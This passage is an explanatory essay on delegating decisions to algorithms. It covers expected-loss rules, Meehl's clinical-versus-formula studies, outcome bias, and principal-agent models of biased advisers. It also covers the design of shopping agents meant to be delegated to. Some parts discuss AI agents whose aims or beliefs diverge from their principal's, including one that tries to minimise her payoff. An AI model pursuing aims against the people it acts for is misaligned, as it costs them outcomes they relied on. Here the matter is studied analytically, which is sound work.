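# When to Hand Decisions to Algorithms, and What Outcomes Show About the Choice

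## Delegation, indistinguishable cases and judging by results

Delegating to an algorithm means letting a computer program choose an action without a person reviewing the choice first, as when a shopper lets a software agent buy a plane ticket or a driver lets the car steer. When an algorithm only gives advice, a person looks at its recommendation before acting. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) models delegation mathematically. It points out that where checking every action first is impossible or takes too long, an algorithm can only take part as a delegate. People may also delegate to save effort as the software improves.

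Deciding when to delegate is hard because people can't see everything that matters about a case. A driver may not know about a hidden driveway ahead, and the car's software may have no data on the big sports event around the corner. Each therefore treats some different situations as the same. A set of cases that a decision-maker cannot tell apart is a category, and the cases in it are indistinguishable to that decision-maker. People and algorithms observe different things, so they have different categories.

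### The expected-loss rule

Put a number on how badly an action turned out and call it the loss. For an insurance claim the loss could be 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one. Greenwood and colleagues use the squared distance between the action taken and the best action, so an error twice as large counts four times as much. The expected loss in a category is the average over the cases in it, weighted by how often each comes up. The rule for delegating is then short:

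Hand over category C if L_A(C) + k < L_P(C).

Here L_A(C) is the algorithm's expected loss in the category, L_P(C) is the person's, and k is any additional loss from handing over the decision, in the same units. k can be negative if delegating saves the person time. The basic model of Greenwood and colleagues has no k, and the person keeps the decision when the two expected losses are equal.

In that model, the person observes her category and compares the two expected losses. She acts herself unless the algorithm's is lower, in which case she hands over the decision and the algorithm acts on what it can observe, which may be quite different from what she observes. The pair's expected loss is the sum, over all the person's categories, of P(C) × min{L_P(C), L_A(C)}, where P(C) is the share of cases that fall in C, and L_P(C) and L_A(C) are the person's and the algorithm's expected losses in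 those cases. The person needs to know which expected loss is lower, but not what the algorithm observes. Greenwood and colleagues make the strong assumption that she knows which is lower, perhaps from earlier handovers or from other users.

An invented example shows the rule at work. A clerk in an insurance office sees only that a claim is "routine". Four fifths of routine claims are plain, and on these the clerk errs in 10% of cases and the algorithm in 2%. The other fifth are odd in some way the clerk can't see. There the clerk still errs in 10%, but the algorithm errs in 30%. For 1,000 claims the expected errors are:

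| Who decides | Errors on 800 plain claims | Errors on 200 odd claims | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk decides everything | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Algorithm decides everything | 16 | 60 | 76 |
| Algorithm decides plain claims, clerk decides odd ones | 16 | 20 | 36 |

The algorithm gets 7.6% of claims wrong on average and the clerk gets 10% wrong, so the clerk should hand over every routine claim as long as doing so costs less than the 2.4-percentage-point reduction in errors is worth. This is right even though it triples the errors on odd claims. Those claims account for 60 of the algorithm's 76 errors, so a manager who reads only the complaints could easily conclude that the handover was a mistake.

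The conclusion depends on what share of routine claims is odd. If that share is q, the algorithm's error rate is 2% + 28% × q, which exceeds 10% when q is above 8/28, or about 29%. Above that share, the clerk should keep all the routine claims, even though neither the clerk nor the algorithm has become better or worse at either kind of claim.

Telling plain from odd would cut the error rate to 3.6%, a bigger gain than the handover itself brings. The minimum inside the sum explains why. Splitting a category lets the person take the lower of the two losses in each part separately, and that can never be worse than one choice for the whole, provided she knows the losses in each part. (A designer can also work from the other end and fit the algorithm to the categories that people will hand over.)

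### Meehl and the broken leg

Psychologists and sociologists were comparing people's predictions with those of formulas long before anyone could hand a decision to software. In 1928 the sociologist Burgess published a study of 3,000 people on parole from Illinois prisons. For each, he counted how many of 21 facts, such as the type of crime and the number of earlier offences, pointed towards success or failure. Prison psychiatrists had also made forecasts. Two of them were right 85% and 80% of the time when they predicted success, against 76% for the count, but only 30% and 51% of the time when they predicted failure, against 69% for the count. The psychiatrists also left some cases as "doubtful", while the count covered everybody.

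Those percentages come from a 1954 book by Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota. The book drew wide attention to the question of whether an expert thinking over the facts about a person ("clinical" prediction) does better than a formula or table using the same facts ("statistical" or "actuarial" prediction). According to the extracts in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl found 16 to 20 relevant studies, depending on how strict one was, and in all but one the formula did about as well as the clinician or better. Meehl cautioned that nearly all the studies concerned success in training, reoffending or recovery from psychosis, and that readers knew little about how skilled the clinicians were.

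One of the studies, by Sarbin, compared counsellors with an equation at predicting the grades of 162 first-year students. The equation used only high-school rank and an aptitude score. The counsellors had both of these plus more tests, an eight-page form and an interview. For men, the equation's predictions correlated .45 with actual grades and the counsellors' .35; for women, the figures were .70 and .69. Meehl saw no significant difference between the methods in 1954, but by 1996 he was calling the gap for men significant, so it is best not to rely on that gap. Still, the extra information did not make the counsellors' predictions more accurate than the equation's.

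*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) summarises 136 studies comparing clinicians with formulas. The formula clearly won in 64, the clinician clearly won in 8, and the other 64 were about equal. A clear win meant a gap of roughly 60% correct against 50%. In most of the studies the clinician had more information than the formula used, and the eight wins for clinicians had nothing obvious in common. The full analysis, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues), puts the formula's average advantage at about 10%. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), which covers 67 studies of mental health practitioners, reports only "somewhat greater accuracy" for statistical methods.

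So the formula usually ties or wins by a modest margin. Grove and Meehl describe the literature as almost 100% consistent, which is true only if ties count for the formula. They count ties that way because the formula is cheaper. Meehl once calculated that a case conference at the Veterans Administration cost the taxpayer at least 12 times as much as a clerk applying a formula. In the rule above, k was negative, so a tie in accuracy is enough to justify handing the decision to the formula.

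Meehl also supplied the standard objection to his own finding. Suppose a sociologist's equation gives Professor X a probability of .84 of going to the cinema on Friday night. If the sociologist then learns that the professor broke his thigh bone a few days ago and is in a hip cast, nobody would stick with .84. The cast is side information, something a person knows about a case that is not among the algorithm's inputs. On those inputs, Professor X is indistinguishable from uninjured colleagues of the same age and habits. Any one such fact is rare, but there are many different ones, and together they could affect a good number of cases.

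Grove and Meehl think that the broken leg case mostly does not justify experts in overruling the formula. In yes-or-no predictions, expert and formula are equally accurate where they agree, and exactly one of them is right where they disagree. If they disagree on 20 cases out of 100 and the expert is right on 12 of those, the expert makes four more correct predictions overall. But experts generally don't outperform the formula, so they can't be right in most of the disagreements. A hip cast is also an unusually good reason to overrule, because anyone can verify it and everyone knows that it prevents a trip to the cinema. A parole board's hunch about a prisoner's attitude is harder to verify, and its bearing on the prisoner's future behaviour is less clear.

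The arithmetic is sound for disagreements taken all together, but it is less decisive than Grove and Meehl make it sound. In the half of the studies where experts and formula did about equally well, the experts' departures from the formula must have helped about as often as they hurt. Grove and Meehl also concede that many disagreements may come from experts weighing ordinary facts inconsistently, with only a few coming from genuine broken legs. Forbidding experts to act on a broken leg could then make their results worse, because it would remove the good exceptions and leave the inconsistency. They suggested letting experts overrule the formula only on very clear facts, but in 1996 they knew of no study that had tested this.

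In the claims office, too, the average hides a group of cases on which the person does better. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) argue in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* that comparing average performance is often the wrong test, and that it matters more whether human judgement can improve on the best algorithm anyone could feasibly use in that setting.

Finer categories contain fewer cases, though, and it is hard to know how fine to make them. Grove and Meehl illustrate this with Meehl's own chance of dying within the year. The estimate starts with the figure for white men of 75. A damaged heart valve raises it, a daily five-mile walk lowers it, and an enlarged ventricle raises it again. Each figure is correct for its own group, and ten yes-or-no facts are enough to create 1,024 groups. The philosopher Reichenbach recommended the narrowest group with enough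 cases to give a stable figure, but stability is a matter of degree, so his advice doesn't provide a clear stopping point. A clerk who keeps splitting "routine claim" will end up comparing error rates based on a handful of claims each.

### Three questions about one handover

Suppose the algorithm refuses an unusual claim that the office should have paid. Someone who asks whether the office made a mistake may be asking any of three questions.

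- Was the action good? No, since the claim was valid.
- Was the delegate good? That depends on the algorithm's expected loss over all the claims it receives, and one refusal is weak evidence about that.
- Was the choice to delegate good? That depends on how the algorithm's expected loss compares with the clerk's own in the category the clerk could see. At 7.6% against 10%, it was.

People should sometimes use a poor delegate and sometimes turn down an excellent one, depending on how often they would err themselves. Someone who would err half the time should use an algorithm that errs 40% of the time, but someone who errs 0.5% of the time should keep the decision even if the algorithm errs only 1% of the time.

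Delegation quality is a fair grade for the choice. It compares the expected loss under the rule a person used with the expected loss under the best rule available on the same information. The clerk who hands over every routine claim gets full marks, while the clerk who keeps them all falls 2.4 points short. Holding either clerk to the 3.6% in the table would be unfair, because neither has the knowledge needed to reach it. The gap between 7.6% and 3.6% is a reason for the office to find out what makes a claim odd.

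### Outcome bias

People have trouble separating these questions. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, ran five experiments on whether people judge a decision by its result even when they know everything relevant that the decision-maker knew. Without that knowledge, they might reasonably take a bad result as a sign that the decision-maker had ignored something.

In the first experiment, 20 undergraduates rated 15 medical decisions from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a physician chose a bypass operation for a 55-year-old man with chest pain. The operation would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Baron and Hershey afterwards asked eight of the students whether outcomes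 ought to count, and seven said no, although those seven had shown the bias too.

The next three experiments tested possible explanations. With 41 new participants, Baron and Hershey checked whether a good result merely draws attention to the arguments for a decision. It seemed to do so for physicians' decisions to operate but not for the other cases, so attention explains part of the effect at most. They then had 40 people judge money gambles settled by a fair roulette wheel, where nobody could suspect hidden skill. On a scale from −30 to 30, a win raised the rating by about 10 points. The result of the option not taken also mattered. Choosing a certain $200 over an 80% chance of $300 was rated 15.1 when the gamble would have lost and 9.3 when it would have won. In the fourth experiment, the physician who decided did not perform the operation, and Baron and Hershey excluded ratings from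 anyone who thought that outcomes should count. The bias was smaller, at 2.9 points on the same scale, but it remained and also affected predictions of the physician's future competence.

Experiment 5 tested delegation directly. Baron and Hershey asked 111 students to imagine another student choosing between two decks of cards on behalf of both of them, with $20 each for a red card. One deck was half red, and the other was a "mystery deck" of unknown mix. The other student tried each deck once and either won both times or lost both times. Before and after learning the results, participants said whether they would let the student make two more choices for them, at prices from a $5 bonus to a $5 charge. After two wins, 18 participants became more willing and 1 became less willing, while after two losses, 5 became more willing and 20 became less willing. The other 67 did not change their answers.

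A reasonable response to evidence does not fully explain this. Drawing a winning red card from the mystery deck is a reason to stay with that deck, and drawing a losing black card is a reason to leave it. So a student who began with the mystery deck, lost and then switched had chosen better than one who won and then switched. Participants still became less willing to trust the loser and more willing to trust the winner.

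The samples were small and made up of students, and the handover was imaginary. The participants in the last experiment were taking Baron's course on decision-making, and more than half of them correctly ignored the result. Still, the basic effect looks solid. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) reports a successful preregistered replication of the first experiment with 692 people online.

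Baron and Hershey use the cards to explain the proper use of results. Drawing from a mystery deck teaches people something about its mix, which they already know if the deck is ordinary. Software in a new job is usually closer to the mystery deck. Suppose the clerk doesn't know whether odd claims make up one fifth of the routine ones or two fifths. The algorithm's error rate is 7.6% if they make up one fifth and 13.2% if they make up two fifths. Each error the clerk discovers should multiply the odds on the worse mix by about 1.7, and each correct decision should lower them by about 6%, so it takes roughly nine correct decisions to cancel one error. A single failure should therefore change the clerk's estimate a little, and a long run of results can settle which mix is the true one.

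### Counterfactual outcomes

A long run of results establishes how good the delegate is. Whether the clerk was right to delegate also depends on how the clerk would have done on the same claims, which the clerk never decided. A counterfactual outcome is what would have happened if the other agent had decided, or if someone had taken the other action. Baron and Hershey could tell participants how the rejected gamble would have turned out because they had invented the gamble. They note that in medicine the outcome of the option not chosen is usually unknown.

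The clerk's 10% in the example is also invented, and a real office would have to estimate it. It could use claims from before the software arrived, but the mix of claims may have changed since. It could also use the claims the clerk still handles, but the clerk may have kept those because they looked different. To deal with a version of this problem, Grove and Meehl included only studies in which both methods made predictions about the same people, and excluded comparisons in which clinicians could skip the hard cases but the formula could not. Comparing both methods on the same cases is easier with forecasts than with decisions, because many people can forecast the same case, but an office can act on it in only one way. An office can come close by having the clerk also decide a random sample of the delegated claims, provided that it later learns the right answer whichever way the decision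 went. Often nobody learns the right answer. In bail cases, for example, a court finds out whether a defendant would return only if a judge releases them, which statisticians call a selective labels problem.

Even exact error rates for the algorithm and the clerk don't determine how many of the algorithm's errors the clerk would have avoided. On the 200 claims that are odd, the algorithm errs 60 times and the clerk would err 20 times. If the clerk's 20 errors all fall on claims that the algorithm also gets wrong, the clerk would have avoided 40 of the algorithm's errors. If none do, the clerk would have avoided all 60. On the plain claims, the clerk would have avoided anywhere from none to all of the algorithm's 16 errors. So the clerk would have avoided at least 40 and at most 76 of the algorithm's 76 errors. Statisticians call these two limits bounds, meaning the limits that the data and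 the stated assumptions put on an unknown quantity. The decision to delegate doesn't depend on where in this range the true number lies, because the rule uses only the averages. But a claimant can't learn from the two error rates whether the clerk would have paid her, because that is a question about one case.

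## An adviser who knows more but wants something different

The clerk and the software in the claims office shared the goal of correct decisions and differed only in the information they had. Many delegates also have aims of their own. A financial adviser usually knows more about investments than the client does, but also earns fees that the client would rather not pay. Economists and philosophers call the person responsible for a decision the principal, and they call the person or program that knows more and may have different aims the agent. The principal has to choose whether to hand over a whole class of decisions before she knows the agent's judgment on any of them.

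### When the aims are the same

Even an agent that shares the principal's aims is worth using only if its opinions are a better guide than her own. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) defines two ways she might think they are.

She *values* the agent if, for every possible decision problem, she expects at least as good a result from letting the agent choose as from picking any option herself. She *totally trusts* the agent if, for every quantity X and every number t,

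E[X | E_A(X) ≥ t] ≥ t.

Here E is the principal's expectation and E_A(X) is the agent's estimate of X. In words, if the principal learned that the agent's estimate of X was at least t, her own estimate would be at least t too. Dorst and colleagues prove that value, which concerns decisions, and total trust, which concerns opinions, imply each other.

The proof that valuing an agent implies totally trusting it is easy to follow, though the converse takes much more work to prove. Suppose an agent always estimates a project's worth at either 10 or 4, and the principal would expect the project to be worth only 6 if she learned that the estimate was 10, so she doesn't totally trust the agent. If the agent has to choose between the project and a sure 9, it takes the project whenever it estimates 10, which she expects to bring her 6, and takes the 9 otherwise. She would do better to take the 9 every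 time, so she doesn't value the agent either.

Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) give a small example in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*. The world is in state a or state b, and the principal thinks each has a 50% chance. The agent is 80% confident of a when a is true, and 90% confident of b when b is true. A bet on a pays 1 in state a and loses 1 in state b, and a bet on b does the reverse. The principal expects 0 from either bet. The agent expects 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 from betting on a in state a, and 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 from betting on b in state b. It therefore picks the winning bet in both states, and the principal expects 1 from delegating. She would also delegate any other decision about a and b, since the agent is closer to the truth than she is in both states. Dorst and colleagues describe the opposite case, an "anti-expert" that is only 20% confident of whichever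 state is true. It always picks the losing bet, so delegating to it loses 1.

The principal can trust the agent without adopting its probabilities. Suppose the agent is 80% confident of a only when a is true. If the principal learned that the agent had this opinion, she would become certain of a. Under an older principle, Reflection, she would be only 80% confident. The agent could draw the same conclusion as the principal if it knew its own opinion, so it must be unsure what that opinion is. Dorst and colleagues call such an expert modest. If an agent is certain of its own opinions, the principal must adopt its probabilities exactly in order to value it for every decision.

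A good accuracy record on one measure isn't enough for this kind of trust. Dorst and colleagues show that valuing an agent is equivalent to expecting its estimates to be more accurate than one's own on every reasonable measure. They also construct an example in which the principal expects an expert to have the better squared-error score on every proposition, yet the expert fails even a weaker test of trust. Such an expert would be a poor choice for at least some decisions.

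If the principal and the agent have the same aims and have time to talk, the principal loses nothing by hearing the agent's opinion and then deciding herself. This changes when the agent has an interest in misleading her.

### A biased agent: delegate, ask for advice or decide alone

In the standard economic model, the right action depends on a number m, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The agent knows m and the principal doesn't. If the action is y, the principal's loss is (y − m)² and the agent's is (y − m − b)², so the agent prefers an action higher than the principal's ideal by b, its bias. For example, m could be the right budget for a project, in millions, and the agent a manager who always wants to spend a bit more.

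A manager who is free to choose sets the budget at m + b, so the principal's loss is b². If the principal decides alone, her best choice is 1/2, and her average loss is 1/12. She therefore does better by delegating when b² is below 1/12, or b is below about 0.29. The economist Bengt Holmström developed this way of analysing delegation in work from 1977 and 1984.

Suppose b is 0.1. A principal who later looked up the right budgets would find that the manager had overspent by 0.1 every time. In one case out of five, when the right budget m is between 0.4 and 0.6, her uninformed choice of 0.5 would have been closer. Delegating is still much better on average, with a mean squared error of 0.01 against 0.083 for always choosing 0.5.

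She could also ask the manager for m and set the budget herself, but if she took the answer at face value, the manager would report m + b. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out what such a manager can credibly communicate. In equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its behaviour, the manager reveals only which of several intervals contains m. With b = 0.1 there can be at most two intervals, 0 to 0.3 and 0.3 to 1. She sets the budget at the midpoint of the reported interval, 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". At m = 0.3 the manager would like 0.4, which is equally far from both budgets, so it has no reason to lie on either side of the boundary. The average loss is 0.3³/12 + 0.7³/12, or about 0.031, which is about three times the loss from delegating.

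| Bias b | Principal decides alone | Best advice-only equilibrium | Agent decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.083 | 0.016 | 0.003 |
| 0.10 | 0.083 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| 0.20 | 0.083 | 0.061 | 0.040 |
| 0.27 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.073 |
| 0.30 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.090 |

Taking advice from this agent is never better than delegating, except where the advice is worthless and she should decide alone. Advice with N intervals gives her a loss of 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3, which is more than the loss of b² from delegating whenever N is 2 or larger. Once b reaches 0.25, only one interval is left and the advice carries no information.

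Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, compared delegating a decision with asking for advice. He found that a principal does better to delegate as long as the conflict of aims is not too large relative to her own uncertainty. He also found that keeping a right of veto usually leaves her worse off, unless the conflict is extreme. This is useful to know because many managers would think of a veto as a safeguard with no downside.

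Holmström also studied a principal who sets limits in advance and lets the agent choose freely within them. In the budget example, the best limit is a cap at 1 − b. At b = 0.1, a cap of 0.9 only reduces the loss from 0.010 to 0.0087. At b = 0.4, a cap of 0.6 reduces it from 0.16 to 0.075, which is less than the loss from deciding alone. With the best cap, delegating is better than deciding alone up to b = 0.5.

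All these figures assume that the principal knows b. Herrmann and colleagues object that this is unrealistic for AI systems, and their own framework treats the agent's aims as uncertain. This uncertainty matters even in the budget example, because the expected loss from a free hand is the average of b², which can be much larger than the square of the average b. Suppose the manager has no bias with probability 90% and a bias of 1 with probability 10%. The average bias is still 0.1, but the expected loss is 0.1 rather than 0.01, so the principal should no longer give the manager a free hand. A cap of 0.9 would cut the loss to about 0.025 and make delegation worthwhile again. A cap seems to help far more when the principal is unsure of the bias than when she knows it is small.

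### Delegating everything and delegating one kind of decision

The manager with a known bias of 0.1 is a good delegate for budgets, but the principal shouldn't delegate every conceivable decision to that manager. Herrmann and colleagues prove that delegating every decision would require two conditions. Suppose the principal learned exactly what the agent believes and wants. If she would then strictly prefer one act to another, the agent must strictly prefer it too. And whenever the agent thinks X more likely than Y, she must be at least as confident of X as of Y. If either condition fails, there is some decision that she would rather make herself.

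The proof constructs a decision around a single disagreement between the principal and the agent. In the manager's case, suppose the options are 0.5 and 0.6 when m is between 0.45 and 0.55, and both options lead to the same result otherwise. The manager picks 0.6 whenever the choice matters, but the principal knows, even without knowing m, that 0.5 would be better. One such case is enough to break the condition, because valuing an agent means being willing to delegate every problem.

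The theorem requires the agent to be certain of its own beliefs and aims, which rules out the modest agent in the two-state example. It also requires the available acts to be rich enough to include made-up choices like the one about 0.5 and 0.6. The result depends mostly on this second condition. Real principals hand over budgets or travel bookings, and they don't have to hand over every problem that a mathematician could construct from the parts. The theorem is therefore a good argument against unlimited delegation, but it is little help in judging whether a particular agent is good enough for a particular job.

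Herrmann and colleagues use a bet on rain to show how much easier the narrow case is. The bet pays 1 − x if it rains and loses x if it doesn't, and the principal doesn't yet know x. She thinks rain has a 50% chance. The agent's probability will be either 60% or 40%, but she considers the agent so underconfident that she is sure it will rain if that probability is 60% and sure it won't if it is 40%.

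She should delegate, whatever x turns out to be. If x is 0.5, her expected gain from deciding alone is zero. The agent accepts only when its figure is 60%, which happens half the time, and she then wins 0.5, so delegating is worth 0.25 on average. If x is 0.3, both would accept regardless, and if x is 0.9, both would refuse, so she loses nothing by delegating. They still disagree at 0.9, because she would take the bet if she knew the agent's figure was 60%, while the agent turns it down.

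In this example, the principal and the agent have the same aims and differ only in their beliefs. It shows that narrowing the job can let a principal delegate to an agent with imperfect beliefs. Evidence that this also works when their aims differ has to come from the budget model.

*Local Trust*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, describes the opposite error. Alice, a weather forecaster, is somewhat overconfident, so when she says 75%, your best estimate is 70%. Letting her decide is still better than deciding without her forecast, whatever the payoffs. If you can hear her forecast first, acting on your 70% is better still. Most everyday trust is limited to particular subjects. Dorst and colleagues point out that people defer to a forecaster about tomorrow's weather but not about whether to throw out last weekend's bananas.

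Herrmann and colleagues assume that both sides are rational, meaning that each has consistent probabilities, ranks outcomes consistently and picks the option with the highest expected value. They admit that this rarely holds, particularly for neural networks, whose preferences may be circular or change with context. They reply that the model is a benchmark that people can adjust for their own limitations. They also argue that if unlimited delegation demands near-perfect agreement even when the agent is rational and easy to understand, delegating to an opaque system can only be harder.

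The second reply is reasonable as a warning, although a theorem about rational agents strictly covers only them. The reply doesn't support the encouraging results. The loss from delegating the budget is b² only if the manager adds the same b each time. If the manager's bias depends on how someone words the request, the principal can't use last year's budgets to predict this year's. She needs evidence from the kind of requests she will actually make.

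### How handing over changes effort

The budget manager knows m from the start, but most agents have to find things out, and how hard they try can depend on who has the final say. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A boss who is short of information will approve whatever a subordinate proposes, for fear of picking something worse, so the subordinate has real authority without the formal right. If the boss transfers that right too, the boss gives up control, but the subordinate has more reason to investigate because nobody can overrule him.

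*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts this model to an organisation with a human employee and an AI. The AI finds the organisation's best project with probability E and otherwise finds nothing. The employee finds her own favourite with probability e, and a higher e takes her more effort. Her favourite gives the organisation a fraction α of the value of its best project, and that best project gives her a fraction β of the value of her favourite. Whoever has authority uses the other's suggestion if they have found nothing.

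If the AI has authority, the employee's work matters only when the AI fails, so her gain from extra effort is proportional to 1 − E. If she has authority, the gain is proportional to 1 − Eβ, which is at least as large. Either way, a better AI makes her try less, which Athey and colleagues compare to falling asleep at the wheel.

The effect can be large. Take E = 0.5, α = 0.9 and β = 0.5, and let the employee's effort cost be e²/2 when her favourite project is worth 1 to her. The organisation's payoffs, with its best project worth 1, are then:

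| Arrangement | Employee's e | Organisation's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1 | 0.90 |
| AI has authority | 0.5 | 0.725 |
| Employee has authority, AI suggests | 0.75 | 0.80 |

A planner who assumed that the employee would work as hard as before would forecast 0.95 from giving the AI authority. The organisation would get 0.725, less than it had without any AI. This is a problem for the expected-loss rule, which treats the person's loss as fixed when comparing it with the algorithm's. In this model, the employee's record from before the AI arrived overstates how well she will do as its backup.

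These numbers depend on the effort cost. Athey and colleagues prove that a more reliable AI always helps the organisation if the employee's aims are far enough from its own, or if her effort doesn't respond too strongly to the AI's reliability. A nearly perfect AI should replace her ("replacement AI"), and a weak one can support a well-aligned employee who keeps trying ("augmentation AI"). More strangely, an organisation may want an "unreliable AI" that is worse than the technology allows, so that employees stay alert, or an "antagonistic AI" whose choices employees dislike so much that they work to avoid them. Both results follow from the model's assumptions, but the model is purely theoretical, so an organisation would need to measure how much its own staff slacken before deliberately making its AI worse.

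### Reach

So far the principal and the agent have faced the same problems. Herrmann and colleagues add that an agent may have options the principal lacks, and may get into situations she would never have met. For example, an automated negotiator could end up in high-stakes negotiations that its owner would not have entered. Herrmann and colleagues call this the agent's reach.

In their example, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and aims, and each opens a box if its average payoff is at least zero. Alice can reach three boxes and Bob can reach five, and every box within a person's reach is equally likely to come up.

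| Box | Possible payoffs | Average | Decision | Available to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6, 3, 9 | 2 | Open | Both |
| 2 | −8, −4, 12 | 0 | Open | Both |
| 3 | −10, 2, 3 | −1.67 | Leave | Both |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | Open | Bob |
| 5 | 5, 5, 5 | 5 | Open | Bob |

Alice averages 0.67 a box and Bob averages 1.9, so she should delegate to him. But Bob is no better at judging boxes than she is. He would make the same decisions as Alice about the first three boxes, and his advantage comes entirely from the other two.

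Bob could even be a worse judge than Alice and still get better results. Suppose he opened every box without thinking. He would lose 1.67 on average whenever the third box came up, but his overall average would be 1.57, more than twice Alice's. On the three boxes they share, he would average 0.11 against her 0.67. Anyone who compared their overall records would wrongly conclude that Bob had the better judgement. Comparing only the shared boxes would rank their judgement correctly, but someone who relied on that comparison would wrongly advise Alice against delegating.

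Better options can also outweigh an agent's bad intentions. Herrmann and colleagues note that Alice should delegate even to a Bob who tries to minimise her payoff, if the worst of his options is better for her than the best of hers. Conversely, she may be right to refuse an agent whose judgement she trusts completely, if that agent would face much worse problems than she would.

The principal therefore has to compare her expected results on the problems she would meet with the agent's expected results on the problems it would meet. Once she has delegated, she sees only the agent's problems. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that, where decisions repeat and stakes are low, she could sometimes decide herself and sometimes delegate, and track the average payoff from each. In preliminary simulations, a standard learning rule that works this way settled on the better choice, and did so reliably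 when payoffs didn't vary much. They add that trial and error becomes less useful as the stakes rise.

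## A shopping agent: designing for the decisions it will be given

The principals in the budget and box examples could not change the agent, but a company that builds one can choose what it will be good at. Greenwood and colleagues ask how the company should choose, given that people will hand over some decisions and keep others. In their running example, a shopper knows her own preferences but not the market trends, while a shopping agent observes the market trends but only some of her preferences. They find that the agent with the best average results over all purchases can be a poor one to delegate to, and that the best one to delegate to can have very poor average results.

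### The model

Each case, or state, is a list of yes-or-no features, so d features make 2^d possible states. Every state has a probability and one right action, which is a number, such as the amount to spend. The person observes some of the features and the algorithm observes some. They may share features, and there may be features that neither observes. A person who observes two features therefore has four categories, and so does an algorithm that observes two. (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, start from the algorithm's categories and use human judgement to tell apart the cases within them.)

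The designer first fixes one action for each of the algorithm's categories. The shopper then observes her category, C, and follows the expected-loss rule with no extra cost k. If she delegates, the algorithm does not receive C and takes the action that the designer fixed for its own category, K.

Because the loss is the squared distance from the right action, the shopper's best action in a category is the average of the right actions in it, and her expected loss there is their variance. Her best action doesn't depend on the algorithm, so the designer only has to choose the algorithm's actions to minimise the pair's expected loss, which Greenwood and colleagues call the team loss. They deliberately assume that the designer knows every probability and every right action, because a problem that is hard for a fully informed designer is at least as hard for a real one.

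### The four-by-four grid

In their main example, the shopper and the algorithm each observe two features that the other doesn't, so each has four categories and there are 16 equally likely states. Each entry below is the right action in one state, which we can read as the number of dollars to spend. C3 might be a gift on which the shopper always spends $40.

| | K1 | K2 | K3 | K4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
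| C1 | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| C2 | 0 | 8 | 40 | 0 |
| C3 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| C4 | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 |

On her own, the shopper spends 12 in C1, C2 and C4, the average of each of those rows, and she spends 40 in C3. Her expected loss is (4² + 12² + 28² + 12²)/4 = 272 in C1, the same in C2 and C4, and zero in C3.

An ordinary machine-learning approach would fit the algorithm to all 16 states. The best action for each column is then the column's average, which gives (14, 12, 40, 10). Greenwood and colleagues call this algorithm oblivious, because its designer ignores that someone has to choose to delegate to it. In C1 it loses (6² + 12² + 0² + 10²)/4 = 70, less than the shopper's 272, so she delegates. She also delegates in C2 and C4, but she acts herself in C3, where she makes no errors and the algorithm would lose 590.

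So the algorithm never handles C3, yet the 40s in that row have raised its actions in three of the four columns. A designer who averages only over C1, C2 and C4 gets (5.33, 2.67, 40, 0), which is the optimal delegate, the algorithm with the lowest possible team loss.

| Expected loss | Shopper | Oblivious algorithm | Optimal delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| In C1 | 272 | 70 | 3.6 |
| In C2 | 272 | 78 | 14.2 |
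| In C3 | 0 | 590 | 1,049 |
| In C4 | 272 | 70 | 3.6 |
| Alone, over all states | 204 | 202 | 268 |
| In a team with the shopper | – | 54.5 | 5.3 |

The optimal delegate cuts the team loss by about 90% compared with the oblivious algorithm. Used alone, however, it performs worse than both the oblivious algorithm and the shopper without any help. A reviewer who tested both algorithms on a random sample of purchases would choose the wrong one, and might well conclude that the shopper should use neither.

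The company would make a different mistake if it looked only at the delegated purchases and so let the agent buy everything. The optimal delegate's average loss on the delegated purchases is about 7, which is excellent, but its average loss on all purchases would be 268, because the shopper had been keeping back exactly the ones the agent gets wrong.

The ranking in the table holds throughout the model, where a team never does worse than either of its members alone. The oblivious algorithm always does at least as well as the optimal delegate when each works alone, and the optimal delegate always does at least as well as the oblivious algorithm in a team. Greenwood and colleagues cite two earlier studies of people working with algorithms (one on chess) in which the best standalone algorithm was a worse partner than one designed for collaboration.

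### Choosing which categories to keep

The optimal delegate can't observe which row it is in, but the designer knows that the shopper won't delegate in C3. Delegation therefore rules out C3, so the algorithm can ignore that case, which is why it can spend nothing in K4.

Greenwood and colleagues prove that the designer only has to search over sets of the shopper's categories, not over all possible combinations of actions. For each set, the designer considers an algorithm that takes, in each column, the average right action over the categories in that set. The best set gives an optimal delegate, and the shopper will choose to delegate in exactly those categories (ties aside).

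With squared loss, the expected loss for any set is a sum of variances, each weighted by how often its states come up. Each category left to the shopper adds the variance along its row, and each column adds the variance among the rows that the algorithm keeps. In the grid, leaving C3 to the shopper adds nothing. The remaining errors are in K1, where the values in the algorithm's rows are 8, 0 and 8, and in K2, where they are 0, 8 and 0. Each of these columns adds 14.2 × 3/16 = 2.67, for a total of 5.33. If the algorithm keeps C3 as well, the four columns add 59, 68, 0 and 75, for a total of 202.

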